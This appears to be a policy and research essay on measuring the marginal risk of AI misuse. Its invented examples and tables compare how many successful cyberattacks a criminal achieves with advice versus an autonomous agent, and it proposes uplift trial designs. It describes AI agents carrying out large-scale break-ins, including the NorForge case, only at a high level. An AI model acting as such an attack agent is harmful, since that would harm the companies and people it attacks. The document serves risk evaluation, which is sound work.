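When an AI system gives advice, evaluators should compare that advice with what the same person could learn elsewhere. When the system does the work, they should compare it with the labour, software or other AI that the person could otherwise use. They should also consider total harm over a fixed period, because an agent can fail more often than a person and still break into many more systems in a year.

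### The four factors of expected harm

The expected harm from one type of attack over a year is:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The counterfactual risk of an AI system, which many papers call its *marginal risk*, is this product with the system minus the same product with the baseline. Information and execution uplift tend to change different factors.

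| Factor | Information uplift | Execution uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Rises if some people lacked only knowledge | Can also rise among people who lack the skill to use advice |
| Attempts per attacker | Rises a little if people waste less time | Can rise greatly, because agents can work on many targets at once |
| Chance of success | Rises if the advice is good | Rises or falls, depending on whether the agent is better than the person it replaces |
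| Harm per success | Rises if people learn to choose or exploit victims better | Rises if agents get more out of each victim, but falls if they go after smaller ones |

Murray and colleagues, whose cyberattack models use these factors, distinguish three kinds of uplift. "Efficacy uplift" is the change in the chance of success. "Volume uplift" is the change in total attempts, calculated as the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker. "Target uplift" means attackers can move to larger, more valuable or better-defended victims, and it has no simple formula. The researchers found no clear sign of target uplift in their ransomware scenarios, where more attackers went after small companies as AI improved but the number going after large ones barely changed.

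### Twenty attempts or 1,200

Suppose a criminal tries to break into 20 companies a year and succeeds 10% of the time. These figures and the improvements in the table are invented.

| Help | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Better information | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| An agent | 1,200 | 8% | 96 |

A study that measured only success per attempt would find that the agent makes the criminal less effective, because the success rate falls by 2 percentage points. Over the year, however, the criminal has 48 times as many successes. The agent would need only 25 attempts to match what the criminal achieves unaided.

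If each success does $10,000 of damage, the counterfactual risk is $10,000 a year for the information and $940,000 for the agent. The second figure would be too high if the agent mostly got into smaller companies. But even if its victims lost only $1,000 each, the total would be $96,000 a year, compared with $20,000 without AI.

The success rate might also fall as defenders learn to recognise the attack. If the agent succeeded in 8% of its first 200 attempts and 1% of the remaining 1,000, it would have 26 successes, still 13 times the unaided number.

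Real attackers may not be able to increase their attempts this much. Murray and colleagues compare the factors by taking the logarithm of each one's change, which turns multiplication into addition, and then finding each factor's share of the total. In the invented example, the rise in attempts accounts for about 95% of the total change, and the lower success rate accounts for the other 5%, in the opposite direction. In their own nine scenarios, attempts per attacker were never the largest driver. The reasons included a greater risk of police detection and a lack of infrastructure for running more attacks.

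However, those estimates came from simulated experts. The NorForge case, which involved more than 1,200 sites in about two weeks, is better evidence that the number of attempts can rise sharply, at least against websites.

### Learning elsewhere and getting the work done elsewhere

For information, the question is what the same person could find in books, on forums, through an older chatbot or by asking an expert.

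For execution, other sources of knowledge are only part of the comparison. A person may know exactly how to check 10,000 websites for a flaw but not have the months it would take by hand. The comparison should also include what that person could get done without AI, given the same money, time and contacts. In the NorForge case, the models cost about $50 per break-in, so the comparison is with what else the hacker could have bought for that money.

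The right comparison depends on what the attacker already has, as in CSIS's ladder comparison. An intelligence service can assign staff to the work, a ransomware gang can pay specialists, and a lone beginner may have only free software.

Many uplift trials use internet search as the baseline, which works fairly well for testing advice. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues define material uplift as a gain over public tools such as search, open literature and community forums. Search is a weak baseline for testing an agent, because a search engine can find instructions and programs but can't carry out the attack. A beginner who could only read search results might complete none of the attack, and evaluators would count everything the agent did as uplift, including work that free software could have done. Even for advice, search without AI is becoming an artificial baseline, since many search engines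 now show AI summaries, which trials have to block.

### One agent, five baselines

Suppose the criminal in the example could spend the same budget on something other than the agent. Existing attack software might make 2,000 attempts with a 0.5% success rate, hired criminals 100 attempts at 12%, and the best open-weight agent 1,000 attempts at 7%.

| Baseline | Successes a year with the baseline | Successes the new agent adds | What the comparison can hide |
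|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed past year, before useful AI | 2 | 94 | How much of the gain other AI systems already provide |
| Today's public tools, including chatbots that only advise | 3 | 93 | How much those tools have already raised the risk |
| Existing attack software | 10 | 86 | The skill it takes to choose, set up and adapt the software |
| Hired criminals | 12 | 84 | The difficulty of finding them, and the risk that they cheat or go to the police |
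| The best open-weight agent | 70 | 26 | The total risk from AI agents, which may already be unacceptable |

The new agent succeeds 96 times in every row, but the number of successes it adds falls from 94 to 26. A claim that a model adds little risk is therefore not very informative unless the developer names the baseline.

Comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed past year lets evaluators see how much the total risk has grown since then. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of May 2025, OpenAI's biology threshold used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's used online resources from 2023. Amazon used other publicly available research or tools, with no fixed year. The Forum says a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost" but may become too inflexible as the world changes. Past conditions are also hard to reproduce in a trial, because participants can't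 forget what they have learned since then.

Murray and colleagues use a similar baseline, a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest tasks in the chosen benchmarks. They then calculate marginal risk as though every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI. This assumption helps estimate what AI makes possible, but it overstates the current increase in harm if some attackers don't use AI or use it badly.

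It is easy to overlook existing attack software when comparing an agent with an unaided person. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that attackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws. These include fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it fails, and Metasploit, a free framework for testing security. A fair comparison would give people these tools and time to learn them. Otherwise, evaluators may credit the agent with work that older programs could already do.

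Hired criminals are a reasonable baseline for a gang that already pays specialists, but not for somebody planning a massacre, who can't safely hire help. If using AI for a break-in costs much less than hiring someone, AI adds risk even when the hired person would have done better work.

**The best open-weight agent** is the hardest baseline to assess. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This argument holds if the alternatives remain available. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, while nobody can effectively withdraw an open-weight one. A new open-weight model that only matches a closed one could therefore add a lot of risk if the closed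 model's developer later restricts access.

### When the baseline keeps rising

If developers always compare a new model with the best existing one, risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose each model raises expected harm by 20% over the last, and developers accept any increase below 25%. Every release passes, but after ten releases expected harm is about 6.2 times its starting level (1.2¹⁰). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let the total risk from AI grow exponentially.

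Comparing each model with its competitors can even make all of them look harmless. Suppose two companies offer equally capable agents, and the criminal would succeed 96 times a year with either one. If one company withdrew its agent, the criminal could use the other and succeed just as often, so each company can say that its agent adds no risk. If both companies withdrew their agents, the criminal would have only chatbot advice and would succeed 3 times a year.

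According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google's framework allows the company to use marginal risk relative to competitors when justifying a release.

There is a case for comparing models in this way. If a criminal can already download an equally good agent, holding back a new one keeps it from legitimate users without protecting anyone. Other industries also judge new systems against existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

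That principle allows no increase at all, whereas most AI thresholds allow any increase the developer doesn't consider significant. Developers also don't agree on a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they variously use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

Publishing two figures would solve much of the problem. A comparison with a fixed year would show governments how much the total risk has grown, and a comparison with the best current alternative would measure what a developer's own release adds. In the invented example, these figures are 94 and 26 successes a year. Neither is a good substitute for the other, because a government preparing its defences has to deal with all 96 successes.

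### Proposals for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024, when much of the debate was about whether to release model weights openly. They proposed six steps for analysing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
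4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study might still be right, but couldn't show an increase in risk by itself.

They also applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk from open models to be low, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models this way. That reason is much weaker now. In the NorForge case, for example, agents that appeared to use DeepSeek's openly released models found flaws in websites.

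The third and fifth steps are still useful for assessing agents, because many attacks can overwhelm a defence that copes with a few. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which may overwhelm law enforcement by volume alone, even if no individual image is worse than earlier ones.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, covers more of the factors that execution uplift changes. It advises developers to assess marginal risk relative to the tools that attackers already have, including other AI models. It recommends considering whether a model could increase the scale or frequency of malicious activity, reduce its cost or make it more effective, as well as how many malicious actors there may be and what other barriers they face. A developer who followed this advice would consider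 all four factors in the expected-harm formula, though NIST doesn't multiply them together.

The guidance is voluntary, and the latest version appears to be the second public draft, from January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no further progress after the consultation closed that March. The guidance recommends including existing models in the baseline but sets no cutoff date for those models, so a developer could follow it and the baseline could still rise with each release.

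Vaccaro and colleagues focus on experiments. Their ratio of performance with AI to performance without it depends on how evaluators define performance. For the criminal's agent, the ratio is 0.8 if performance means success per attempt and 48 if it means successes per year. They allow measures of speed, such as items processed per minute, so their method can capture throughput uplift if evaluators choose a measure of this kind.

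They also propose a "synergy ratio", which divides the performance of a person with AI by the performance of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. A ratio above 1 means the combination outperforms both.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying factors such as the AI's access to tools, but people use AI in only one of the three conditions in their minimum design. If that AI is an agent that can also explain its work, the trial can't separate information uplift from execution uplift.

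### A trial with four groups

Evaluators could separate information uplift from execution uplift by giving some people only AI advice and others an AI agent. Each group would attack the same simulated companies with the same time limit and budget. The results below are invented and scaled up to a year.

| Group | What it has | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Ordinary tools, including existing attack software | 2 |
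| Person with advice | The same tools and a model that can only chat | 3 |
| Person with agent | The same tools and the same model, able to act | 96 |
| Agent alone | The same tools, one written instruction and no further human help | 80 |

The information uplift is the difference between people with advice and people alone, which is 1 success a year. Letting the model act adds another 93. People with the agent have 16 more successes than the agent alone, so human guidance helps, and the synergy ratio is 96 ÷ 80, or 1.2. If people with the agent had only 60 successes, human guidance would be reducing the number of successes.

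The 93 extra successes are an imperfect measure of execution uplift, because an agent may also explain things that help its user make better decisions. Evaluators could partly correct for this by recording every step and who did it.

A few choices in the design would greatly affect the result:

- **Targets.** Each group needs many targets. With only one, an agent that can work on hundreds at once has no chance to show it. The groups also need the same mix of easy and hard targets, or a difference in success rates may only reflect who chose the easier ones.
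- **Defenders.** The simulated companies should respond to attacks and share warnings. Otherwise, the trial may exaggerate the benefit of making more attempts.
- **Measurements.** Evaluators should record attempts, successes, costs and the hours each person spends. An agent that doubles the number of successes is more worrying if its user spends ten minutes a day on it than if they spend ten hours.
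- **Participants.** Attacking 100 targets doesn't turn one person into 100 participants, because the same habits and mistakes affect every attempt. The trial still needs enough people in each group.

Testing the same people with and without AI requires fewer participants than comparing separate groups. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of past studies includes a Meta trial of this type, in which 62 volunteers attempted a cybersecurity challenge. But people learn as they go. If everyone used the AI last, some of their improvement could come from practice, while anyone who used it first might remember its methods when working alone. Using separate groups avoids both problems.

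The four groups allow a comparison only with ordinary tools. To find out what a new agent adds beyond the best open-weight one, evaluators would need a fifth group using the open-weight agent. They could also pay professional security testers to attack the same targets, as a legal substitute for hired criminals.

In a biology trial, every group would need the same equipment. If only the agent had a robotic laboratory, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the robots. Each group should also have the same supply of materials, since materials may limit the number of attempts more than human time does.

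Even a good trial measures only two of the four factors, attempts and the chance of success. Evaluators have to estimate the number of attackers and the harm per success from other evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk without AI from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, but there is less history for estimating how many people would start attacking because agents made it easy. If an agent took ten criminals from 2 successes a year each to 96, it would add 940 successes a year. If its availability also drew in ten new criminals who did equally well, it would add 1,900, and about half of that increase would not show up in the trial.
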